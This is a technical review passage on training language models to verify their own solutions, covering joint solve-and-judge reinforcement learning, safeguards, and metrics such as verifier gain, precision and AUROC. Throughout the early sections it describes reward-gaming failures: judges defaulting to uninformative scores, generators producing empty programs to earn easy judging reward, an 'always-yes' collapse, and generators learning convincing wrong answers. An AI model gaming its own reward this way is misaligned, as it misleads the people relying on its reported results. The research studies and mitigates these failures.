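If the judge becomes more lenient, the solving reward doesn't change, and the judge loses reward for each additional wrong solution that it accepts.

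For the many tasks with no known answer, the model's own verdict can serve as the reward for its solution (r_solve = v). The same weights then produce both the solution and its reward, and no outside information corrects the verdicts when they drift.

### Failures that known answers do not prevent

V1-PairRL improved both solving and judging on programming problems. The rewards for both tasks come from test cases, but Singh and colleagues still had to prevent two kinds of collapse.

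In one failure, the judge gives every program a middling score. With a plain reward of 1 − |v − y|, where v is the rescaled score and y the correct one (1 or 0), a score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 whether the program is right or wrong. A weak judge that always answers 0 or 1 and is right 55% of the time averages only 0.55, and gets nothing when it is wrong. So early in training, the judge loses little by always answering 0.5, but its scores are useless for ranking.

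V1-PairRL's 0.2 cut-off prevents this. For programs A and B, the reward is

r = ½ × Σᵢ 1(|vᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ 0.2) × (1 − |vᵢ − yᵢ|), for i = A, B.

A score of 0.5 now earns nothing, while the weak judge still earns 0.55 by committing. (Neither version rewards honest doubt. A judge that is 60% sure of a program earns the most, on average, by giving it full marks.)

Singh and colleagues also trained a model to judge one program at a time. Without the threshold, that model's solving collapsed too, even though its reward for solving came from test cases. Training against known answers therefore doesn't stop a failure in one role from spreading to the other.

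In the other collapse, the generator writes empty or trivially wrong programs, which are easy to judge. Suppose the two rewards count equally, and on some hard problems the model earns 0.1 for solving and 0.6 for judging, or 0.7 in total. If it writes only empty programs and scores them all 0, it earns nothing for solving but 1.0 for judging. The solving reward never favours an empty program, so the drift towards them presumably comes through the shared weights. Once every program in a group fails, all the solving advantages are zero, and training on solving no longer corrects the drift.

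To prevent this, Singh and colleagues use a pair for judging practice only if at least one of its programs is correct. A model that writes only empty programs then has nothing to judge and earns no reward. But the rule also raises the share of "correct" labels. If three of four programs are correct, three of the six possible pairs have two correct programs and three have one. A judge that gives every program full marks would average 0.75 on these pairs.

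Balancing the labels removes this kind of advantage. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* points out that most solutions are wrong early in training and most are right later, so without balancing, the easy answer changes from No to Yes. The paper's method also drops problems that the model never solves, so empty solutions earn no judging reward either.

*FABSVer* relies on the size of the rewards instead. A correct solution earns 1 if the model's verdict is accurate and 0.5 if it isn't. A wrong solution earns 0.25 if the model marks it as wrong and nothing otherwise. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, an empty answer marked as wrong earns 0.25, while a real attempt marked as wrong earns slightly more, 0.275 on average.

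### The verifier that always says Yes

The danger is greater when the model's verdict is also the reward for its solutions. Suppose a model gets four of ten solutions right, and accepts three of those four and two of the six wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.5. If it learns to get seven right and judges as before, the reward rises to about 0.63. If it instead learns to accept everything, the reward rises to 1 while accuracy stays at 40%.

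*Soft-SVeRL*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Cohere, calls this always-yes collapse. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 had turned each prompt into a checklist, and Command R7B judged its own responses item by item. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and a response that met only some of these requirements earned partial credit. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

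*Soft-SVeRL* gives two causes of this failure. One is correlated priors, meaning that the verifier starts with the same biases as the generator and is most likely to be overconfident about the responses the model writes most often. The other is gradient coupling. Better responses and more lenient verdicts both raise the measured reward, and both come from changes to the same weights, so the training objective does not favor better responses over more lenient verdicts.

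A separate run, with a fixed copy of the initial model as the judge, helps to tell these causes apart. This judge had the same biases but could not become more lenient. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.83%, almost the same as at the start. The runs differ in length, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that shared biases alone kept the reward from improving the model, and that letting the judge change made the model worse.

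The stabilised version has the model judge each item several times, so that no single verdict decides the reward. With eight votes, an item passes if at least six are Yes.

The model also trains as a judge on two kinds of labelled example. Gold examples have known labels and define what counts as satisfying a requirement. Replay examples are the model's own recent responses, which show the judge the current generator's mistakes. The model labels these by voting. With eight votes, a replay example gets the label Yes if it has at least six Yes votes and No if it has three or fewer, and the program leaves out those with four or five. Since the replay labels come from the model itself, only the gold examples can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

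A penalty also lowers the rate of Yes votes on responses that failed some part of the checklist. The full objective is

J = J_solve + λ_v × J_judge − λ_p × J_yes,

where J_yes is the rate of Yes votes on the selected items, and the two weights λ set the strength of the safeguards. Too large a penalty could suppress correct Yes votes as well, since a failed response may still meet most of its requirements.

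| Training for 100 steps | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 73.89 |
| Gold examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Gold examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Gold and replay examples, three votes | 76.27 |
| Gold and replay examples, eight votes | 77.02 |

Each row of the table differs from the one above by about four or five of IFEval's 541 prompts, so the total gain of 3.1 points is better supported than the value of any one safeguard. All of these runs keep both the gold examples and the penalty, so we can't tell which of the two prevents the collapse. They also lasted 100 steps, while the unprotected run lasted 400. Training with a separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B, worked much better, raising the score to 82.41% in 200 steps. Even the stabilised loop doesn't rely only on the model's own verdicts, because the gold examples have known labels.

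### More lenient verdicts or more convincing mistakes

If the reward rises without any gain in accuracy, the judge may have changed, or the generator may have learned to write wrong answers that the original judge would also accept.

Zhou (2026) found this second effect in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou used a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the known ones, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

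In a smaller test, the original judge, with its weights unchanged, accepted 65% of the wrong answers the generator gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. Freezing the judge would therefore not have prevented the problem.

The size of the gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept:

gap = (1 − A) × f − A × m,

where A is the generator's accuracy, f the false positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − A. When the model could reason before answering and was about 84% accurate, the gap after training was only 9 points, compared with 74 in the low-accuracy setting. The loop is thus most dangerous on tasks that the model does badly, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

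Zhou's safeguard makes the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. Telling the judge to recompute the answer left the false positive rate at 71.9%, but making it commit first reduced the rate to 1.2%. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. When Zhou used these verdicts as the reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout training. But the generator worked in a restricted format, and the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the generator got wrong. If the model reasoned equally well in both roles, the judge would probably repeat the generator's mistakes more often.

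A judge that changes during training can also cause most of the decline in answer quality. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions using its own verdicts, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. They measured fidelity, the share of the model's verdicts on its current answers that agreed with GPT-5's, and lowered it in some runs by flipping verdicts. Answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds when fidelity started at 84.8%, but fell by 13.3 points when fidelity started at 72.1%.

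A repeat of the second run used a frozen judge. After the first update, which was the same in both runs, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the generator, but by only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. Two further rounds may have been too few for training to exploit the frozen judge's weaknesses. The fidelity needed for improvement also varied with the model and the task, so 85% is not a general safety limit.

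### Evidence from image generators

Chen and Pan (October 2026) measured both effects in a single experiment in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. They used Scale-RAE, a model that can draw images and answer questions about them. The model judged whether each image it drew matched the prompt, and its raw score for the word "Yes" was the reward.

Drawing and judging used the same language model, which training changed through an adapter. In the shared version, the judge used the model with the adapter. In the frozen version, the judge used it without the adapter. The generator trained the same way in both versions. The training algorithm treated the reward as a fixed number, so the shared judge changed only as a side effect of training the generator.

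Chen and Pan define capture as a rise in the model's own score while independent scores fall. They detected it with three outside image scorers, which had no influence on training in these runs. Scores on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal but matched their prompts less closely, as when a white truck became a van.

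To check whether the judge had deteriorated, they had it score the same pairs of good and bad images, prepared before training, throughout the run. The chance that it ranked a good image above a bad one fell from 0.812 to 0.630 in the shared version and did not change in the frozen one. Sharing therefore damaged the judge, but most of the GenEval loss also occurred with the frozen judge. Zhu and colleagues found instead that sharing accounted for most of the loss, perhaps because they trained for only three rounds.

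A frozen judge also goes out of date. As the generator changed, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels for newer images helped only briefly, and the best correlation after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

The repair lets the judge change with the generator for the first 250 steps, then locks it. After that, the outside scorers rate a small share of the images, and their ratings replace the model's own. The full method also has the judge score noisy versions of each image, and it sends images to the outside scorers when the evolving judge has drifted furthest from the locked copy. The table gives GenEval scores for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a stronger model with a different design.

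| Source of the reward | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.495 | 0.730 |
| Locked judge only | 0.449 | 0.694 |
| Locked judge, with outside scores for 1 image in 16 | 0.544 | 0.755 |
| Full method, with outside scores for about 1 image in 16 | 0.602 | 0.792 |
| Separate judge for every image | 0.560 | 0.768 |

Locking alone left both models worse than before training. Adding outside scores for one image in 16 turned the loss into a gain. On Scale-RAE, the full method took 2.9 seconds per training step, compared with 10.4 for the separate judge.

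### Reference solutions as outside information

Mathematics datasets often include full solutions, which contain much more information than a label. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Carnegie Mellon University, May 2026) uses these solutions to train a verifier without a stronger model or human comments on the verifier's feedback.

The method uses one model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt includes the reference solution. Given an attempted solution, the student writes a verdict and an explanation. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards those the teacher assigns to the same text, and also rewards the student for correct verdicts.

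The teacher has the same weights as the student, and therefore the same biases, but its task is easier. It can compare the attempt with a correct solution and look for where they diverge, instead of solving the problem itself. Its verdict therefore draws on information that the student lacked when it wrote the attempt.

In one test problem, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The generator took the limit to be the plain average of the starting numbers and answered 1010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but the trained one rejected it, explaining that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The correct answer is 1347, because later starting terms stay in the average longer and so count more.

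On competition problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, accuracy after up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science questions, the figures were 21.0% and 2.1%. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly on the mathematics problems, so the teacher's explanations seem to have mattered. The trained verifier's own explanations are still unreliable. For a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer but said an elapsed time of 140 hours was wrong, then calculated 140 hours itself.

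When a generator was trained to revise its solutions using feedback from this verifier, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. When it used its own feedback instead, with no reference solutions at any stage, accuracy rose to 29.8%. Training changed the weights that produced both its solutions and its verdicts, but the verdicts served only as feedback for the next attempt, so more lenient verdicts could not raise the reward by themselves.

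## Measuring a model that checks itself

After joint training, some judging scores were barely higher than a verifier would get by giving every solution the same verdict. Operators often need a measure other than the share of correct verdicts.

### What each measure tells an operator

Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, 80 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 64 of the correct ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. The verifier's true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that it accepts, is 64/80, or 80%. Its false positive rate is 4/20, or 20%. It correctly accepts 64 solutions and correctly rejects 16, so its accuracy is also 80%. Its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 64/68, or 94.1%.

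Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Here it is 94.1 − 80 = 14.1 percentage points. The measure describes rejection sampling, in which the generator writes solutions until the verifier accepts one. If all problems were alike, the accepted solution would be correct 94.1% of the time, compared with 80% for a single unchecked attempt.

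In the table, p is the generator's accuracy, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accuracy | pt + (1 − p)(1 − f) | How often is a verdict right? |
| True positive rate | t | How many correct solutions survive the check? |
| False positive rate | f | How many wrong solutions get through? |
| Precision | pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) | How far can one trust an accepted solution? |
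| Best-of-N accuracy | Share of problems whose top-scoring solution is correct | How good is the answer that the user receives? |
| Verifier gain | Precision − p | How much better is an accepted solution than an unchecked one? |

### Three verifiers with the same accuracy

Accuracy misleads because it counts both kinds of error equally and gives credit for agreeing with a generator that is usually right. With a generator that is right 80% of the time, all three of these verifiers are 80% accurate:

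| Verifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says Yes | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Errs equally on both kinds of solution | 80% | 20% | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| Never accepts a wrong solution | 75% | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The verifier that always outputs Yes is useless. The one that never accepts a wrong solution achieves the largest possible gain, even though it rejects a quarter of the correct solutions. Those rejections matter little if the generator can try again, because it needs an average of 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) attempts per accepted solution, or about 1.7 for this verifier.

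Those rejections hurt performance when the system gets only one attempt. Iyengar tested a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with a language model judging its patches. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues without the judge. Submitting only the patches that the judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%. A positive verifier gain therefore doesn't guarantee improvement when the system can't resample.

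### Measuring the order of the scores

Best-of-N uses only the order of the verifier's scores, so it needs no acceptance threshold. A common measure of that order is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls.

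Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived how this curve determines success on a single problem. With two samples, only the area matters:

improvement over one sample = p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1).

If p is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.8, taking the better-scoring of two solutions adds 15 points.

As N grows, the winner increasingly comes from the very top of the score range, and the rest of the curve stops mattering. Suppose that correct solutions are r times as likely as wrong ones to get the highest scores. Success then approaches rp / (rp + 1 − p). With p at 0.5 and r at 5, that is 83%, however many solutions the generator writes. (If some correct solutions outscore every wrong one, success approaches 100%.)

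Results with a few samples are thus a poor guide to results with many. Dorner and colleagues compared several verifiers on solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for one GSM8K problem. The verifiers' best-of-N accuracy was almost identical up to three samples and then diverged. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at low compute, but a gap opened as compute increased. Dorner and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the curve, results up to any given N are compatible with an eventual success rate of either 0 or 100%. An operator who plans to sample 64 solutions should therefore test the verifier with 64.

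Zhang and colleagues reported both verdict accuracy and best-of-N accuracy, and found that they were correlated. But a verifier that ranks solutions well on one task can do badly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the top-scoring solution was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on N, compared with about 81% for solutions selected by language-model judges. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the top-scoring solution was correct only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call reached 46% to 49%.

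### Does verifier gain predict real gains?

Lu and colleagues tested their measure on 12 instruction-tuned or reasoning models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They paired each model as generator with every model as verifier, including itself, for 144 pairs. For each problem, the generator wrote up to ten solutions, stopping when the verifier accepted one. If the verifier rejected all ten, the system kept the last.

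Lu and colleagues then compared each pair's actual improvement, averaged over nine datasets, with its verifier gain. The correlation was much stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since verifier gain describes unlimited resampling. They concluded that verifier gain reliably predicts the benefit of resampling, and that an operator can estimate verifier gain from a single round of verdicts.

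This is good evidence that the measure ranks pairs roughly correctly, which is how they mainly use it. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, because the correlation would still be perfect if every actual gain were a tenth of the predicted one. A model judged its own solutions in only 12 of the 144 pairs, so the overall correlation mostly reflects pairs of different models.

### Where pooled precision goes wrong

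The appendix to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* calculates precision from the generator's average accuracy over a dataset and the verifier's overall error rates. It therefore pools the solutions to all the problems, which can give a very different result from computing precision for each problem and then averaging.

Take a dataset of two problems. The generator always solves the easy one and solves the hard one 1% of the time, so its average accuracy is 50.5%. The verifier accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. Pooled precision is

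0.505 / (0.505 + 0.495 × 0.1) = 91.1%,

which suggests a gain of about 41 points. But resampling happens separately on each problem. The easy problem was already at 100%. On the hard one, the accepted solution is correct with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 9.2%.

The average over the two problems is 54.6%, so the real gain from unlimited resampling is about 4 points. With a limit of ten attempts, the gain is only 2.6 points.

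Pooling is misleading here because about 90% of the accepted solutions are for the easy problem, where the verifier does not improve accuracy. The 91.1% would be the right figure for a system that attempts each problem once and gives no answer when the verifier rejects the attempt. A user who wants an answer to every problem needs the per-problem average.

The discrepancy cannot be detected from a single round of verdicts, because the pooled figures would be the same if the generator instead solved every problem 50.5% of the time. In that case, resampling really would gain 41 points. The operator has to sample several solutions to each problem to tell the two cases apart.

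Lu and colleagues describe verifier gain as an upper bound on the improvement from resampling. This holds when the verifier is better than chance and its error rates are the same on every problem, because pooled precision is then never lower than the per-problem average. It can fail when the error rates vary. Suppose the generator solves each of two problems half the time. The verifier accepts every solution to the first problem, but on the second it accepts 10% of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones. Pooled precision is 52.4%, so verifier gain is 2.4 percentage points. Resampling without limit until the verifier accepts a solution would reach 50% accuracy on the first problem and 100% on the second, an average improvement of 25 points.

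On GPQA, Iyengar found that judges' true and false positive rates both changed with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar then used rates pooled across questions to predict how much a majority vote of nine judge calls would improve on a single call. The predicted gains were 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points for 4, 16 and 64 solutions per question, but the actual gains were 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8. When Iyengar instead calculated success separately for each question, using a labelled pilot with 32 solutions per question, the predicted gains were 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points.

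The AUROC has the same weakness. A verifier that gives every solution to the easy problem 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1 would have a pooled AUROC above 0.99, because nearly all the correct solutions belong to the easy problem and all the wrong ones to the hard problem. But it could not choose between two solutions to the same problem, so it would add nothing to best-of-N. The effect was milder on SWE-Bench Verified, where the judge's AUROC was 0.79 with all issues pooled and 0.75 within issues.

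### What an evaluation has to state

A verifier's error rate depends on which model generated the solutions. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Iyengar treated the original tests as the verifier and a more thorough set of tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Similarly, on MATH-500, 16 of 19 scoring models with a fixed threshold passed a larger share of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8-billion-parameter version. This pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Part of an apparent difference between generators may therefore come from the threshold, so an evaluation should report both the generator and the threshold.

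*Variation in Verification* (2025) treats the generator's capability, the verifier's ability to solve problems and the difficulty of the problems as separate factors. A model's score for checking another model's solutions doesn't measure self-verification. One table in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports accuracies of this kind.

That table does not give the share of solutions that were correct. Its best score, 69.5%, would be well above chance if half the solutions were correct, but no better than always answering Yes if 70% were. The share also limits the possible gain. A verifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% raises accuracy by 30 points when the generator is right half the time, by 14.1 when it is right 80% of the time, and by 3.7 when it is right 95% of the time. Precision on a test set with equal numbers of right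 and wrong solutions therefore does not carry over to ordinary use.

**What counts as correct.** Lu and colleagues asked their verifiers to consider whether the reasoning was sound, but on most datasets they labelled a solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. A verifier that follows the instructions and rejects a correct answer because of faulty reasoning is therefore marked wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions have the right answer, but five of those use faulty reasoning. A perfect judge of reasoning would have a measured true positive rate of 94% and an accuracy of 95%. Its precision would still be 100%, so this problem affects precision less, at least for a strict verifier. A lenient verifier's scores are inflated instead, because accepting the five faulty solutions counts as correct.

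A verifier's measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats unreadable verdicts. If a verifier gives 60 right verdicts, 15 wrong ones and 25 with no clear Yes or No, its accuracy is 80% when the unreadable ones are discarded and 60% when they count as errors. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a final answer in the required form, from both generators and verifiers. They also limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, so the discarded ones may include many long attempts at hard problems, which would make the remaining results look better. A system in use can't discard an unreadable verdict, so it has to ask again or treat the solution as accepted or rejected.

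Evaluators also have to decide what to do when the verifier accepts none of the attempts. Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt, while Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 attempts and counted the problem as wrong. Half of the solutions rejected by the verifier in the first example are correct, so this choice can noticeably change the result when there are few attempts.

Joint training can raise the accuracy of a model's final answers without making its verdicts more useful, because the model may get better at solving problems instead. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 52.2% on MATH-500 by majority vote. After training only on judging, it scored 55.2% by majority vote and 56.4% by combining the vote with its own verdicts. Better solutions therefore accounted for 3.0 of the 4.2 points gained, and using the verdicts added the other 1.2. To isolate the verifier, the evaluator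 can have the old and new versions judge the same fixed set of solutions, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared different verifiers. The new model's verdicts on its own solutions then need a separate test, since those solutions may contain mistakes that the fixed set lacks.

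## Whether a model accepts its own mistakes

A verifier is useful only if it rejects the mistakes that its generator actually makes. When one model fills both roles, there is a familiar argument that it won't:

1. The generator and the verifier have the same knowledge and habits, because they are the same network.
2. Their errors are therefore correlated, so the model tends to misjudge the problems that it gets wrong.
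3. The verifier therefore accepts the mistakes that it most needs to catch.

The first premise is true almost by definition for a prompted verifier and roughly true for a fine-tuned copy. Whether the second follows depends on why the generator went wrong. Some mistakes are slips, and the model can often catch these. If it multiplies two numbers correctly in four samples out of five, it will probably notice the error in the fifth when it redoes the multiplication. Other mistakes come from something the model has learned wrongly. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it when checking.

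The correlation makes a model less useful as its own verifier, but the model can share many errors with itself and still be of some use. Suppose that on every problem the generator is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 10% of wrong solutions (its false positive rate), 95.5% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 25.5 points over an unchecked solution. If shared errors raise the false positive rate to 60%, the gain shrinks to 7.8 points. It reaches zero only at 90%, when the verifier accepts wrong solutions as often as correct ones.

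### When checking is easier than solving

The usual reply is that checking can be much easier than solving. Sudoku is the standard example. Filling in the grid may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. The check uses little of the reasoning that produced the solution, so a flaw in that reasoning need not affect the check.

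Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this on base models, which have had pre-training on text but no later training to follow instructions. They measured the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the solutions that pass the check − accuracy of all solutions.

In the paper's example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. A model writes five solutions, and three reach the correct answer of $10. The verifier accepts two of the correct solutions and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% across all five solutions and 66.7% among those accepted, so the gap is 6.7 points.

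On a single problem with Yes or No verdicts, this gap equals verifier gain. Over a whole dataset the two can differ, because Song and colleagues compute the gap for each problem and then average, while verifier gain pools all the solutions. In the earlier example of pooling easy and hard problems, verifier gain was about 41 points, but the gap would be about 4. The gap can also be computed for other kinds of check, such as keeping the top-scoring 20% of solutions or the winners of a tournament.

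Song and colleagues gave the models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17.0 percentage points. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained nothing. In the other model families, too, only the largest models improved. Checking such a grid means looking at 12 groups of four digits, which is trivial for a program but evidently wasn't for these models. To explain the results, Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training includes many examples of marking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it.

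Factual questions have no such shortcut, because to check who wrote a novel, a model without a reference book has to recall the same fact it needed to answer. On 3,610 trivia-style questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, but the gap was below one point at every size.

Lu and colleagues later found a similar division among nine benchmarks. Verification helped more on grade-school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT, in which the model assigns true or false to variables to satisfy a list of three-term conditions. It helped less on general knowledge, common sense, graduate-level science and matrix multiplication. They point out that Sudoku and 3-SAT take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check. This can be only part of the explanation, because their puzzles were small. The Sudoku grids had 12 empty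 cells out of 81, and the 3-SAT problems had at most eight variables, which gives at most 256 combinations to try.

### Larger models and repeated rounds

On GSM8K and MATH, Song and colleagues had each model write 128 solutions per problem and judge each one once. Some of the smallest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing with nearly every judging method. Among the rest, the gap did not grow steadily with the amount of computation spent on pre-training. The relative gap did, provided that the judge wrote a rationale and a score from 1 to 10. It divides each problem's gap by the room left for improvement:

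relative gap = (accuracy after the check − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

In the babysitting example, this is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%. Larger models therefore removed a larger share of their errors, but they had fewer to remove.

Song and colleagues also had models of different sizes judge one another. The table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, again with written rationales and scores.

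| Generator | 0.5B as judge | 1.5B as judge | 7B as judge | 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

An operator who already uses the 72B model as a generator can use the bottom row to choose a judge. The best of the four choices is the 72B model itself, which adds 2.28 points. The last column shows where the 72B model is most useful as a judge. It adds 21.60 points for the smallest generator but only 2.28 for itself, the smallest gain in the column. These results could occur even if the model is not especially lenient towards its own work, since a strong generator makes few mistakes and those it makes are hard to find.

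The correlation argument has stronger support over repeated rounds of training. Song and colleagues repeatedly had Qwen-1.5 models solve problems and judge their own solutions, then fine-tuned them on the solutions they accepted. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, partly because the models learned the required answer format. But the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. This training removes mistakes that the model rejects, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones it accepts. The share of problems with at least one correct solution among many samples also fell, which suggests that the models were becoming less likely to produce correct solutions that were already rare.

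Even when the solver and checker share weights, the verdict can depend on how the checker is asked. Song and colleagues compared three ways of asking Qwen-1.5 7B to judge the same solutions: choosing between "Correct" and "Incorrect", reasoning to a Yes or No, and reasoning to a score. The correlations between the results ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, and keeping only solutions that passed several of these checks generally worked better than using one check. Some of the disagreement is random variation, since the model judged each solution only once per method. Still, an operator can let fewer wrong solutions through by asking the same model in different ways.

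### Own, same-family and other-family solutions

Song and colleagues compared judges only within a family. Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. They sorted the models into seven families, counting base models and their post-trained versions separately. Each verifier read a problem and a solution, reasoned about the solution, and called it correct or incorrect. For the 21 post-trained models, Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results separately over its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families.

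Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, slightly larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those from other families. Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they gained no more from checking their own solutions. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

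These averages appear to support the argument from correlated errors, but a low average for self-verification can also arise without a model being especially lenient toward its own answers. The averages hold the judge fixed and change the generator, like the columns of the Qwen-2 table. When a strong model judges other families, most of the generators are weaker than it is and leave more mistakes to catch. In the Qwen-2 table, the four cases of self-verification average 1.9 points and the other twelve average 4.3, although every model belongs to the same family.

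The rise in false positives is harder to dismiss, because the false positive rate is calculated only over wrong solutions and does not depend directly on how many there are. But a strong model's wrong solutions come mostly from the hardest problems, where it is also likely to be weakest as a judge. Separating the effect of difficulty from a model's tendency to accept its own mistakes would require giving the same wrong solutions to the model that wrote them and to other judges of equal ability.

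Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 post-trained models were. They converted the solutions into vectors with a text-embedding model and averaged the cosine similarity between each pair of models over all the problems. There were 24 pairs within model families and 108 across them. In both groups, the verifier accepted wrong solutions more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

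Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second measure of similarity, the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. Short, conventional solutions get high probabilities from almost any model, so they first subtracted each generator's average over all verifiers. As similarity increased, false positives again increased and gains across families decreased.

Both measures may still reflect the models' ability as well as how they reason. Two strong models often write similar solutions because both are right, and the mistakes they make are hard for either to spot. The families also overlap. The models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1, but a Qwen2.5 model that judges them still counts as coming from another family. This overlap probably makes the measured difference between families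 smaller.

Reasoning training also appears to make models more likely to accept their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with post-trained versions that had gone through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Solving accuracy improved by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and their gain from self-verification fell. Their gain from judging solutions by other model families rose, especially for Qwen3.

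Some of that fall would have happened even if the verifier had not changed, because a more accurate generator leaves less room for improvement. But this cannot explain why the false positive rate rose.

### Models that already check while they solve

Lu and colleagues propose that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait", "hold on" and "that's wrong". They found at least one such phrase in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

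This is good evidence that the families solve problems in different styles. A solution counts if it contains a single match, so "wait" in a problem about buses could produce a false one. False matches must be rare in short solutions, or Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 would have scored higher on the same problems, but they are more likely in a chain of several thousand words. The search also misses some real checks, such as when a solution substitutes x = 3 back into the equation without announcing it.

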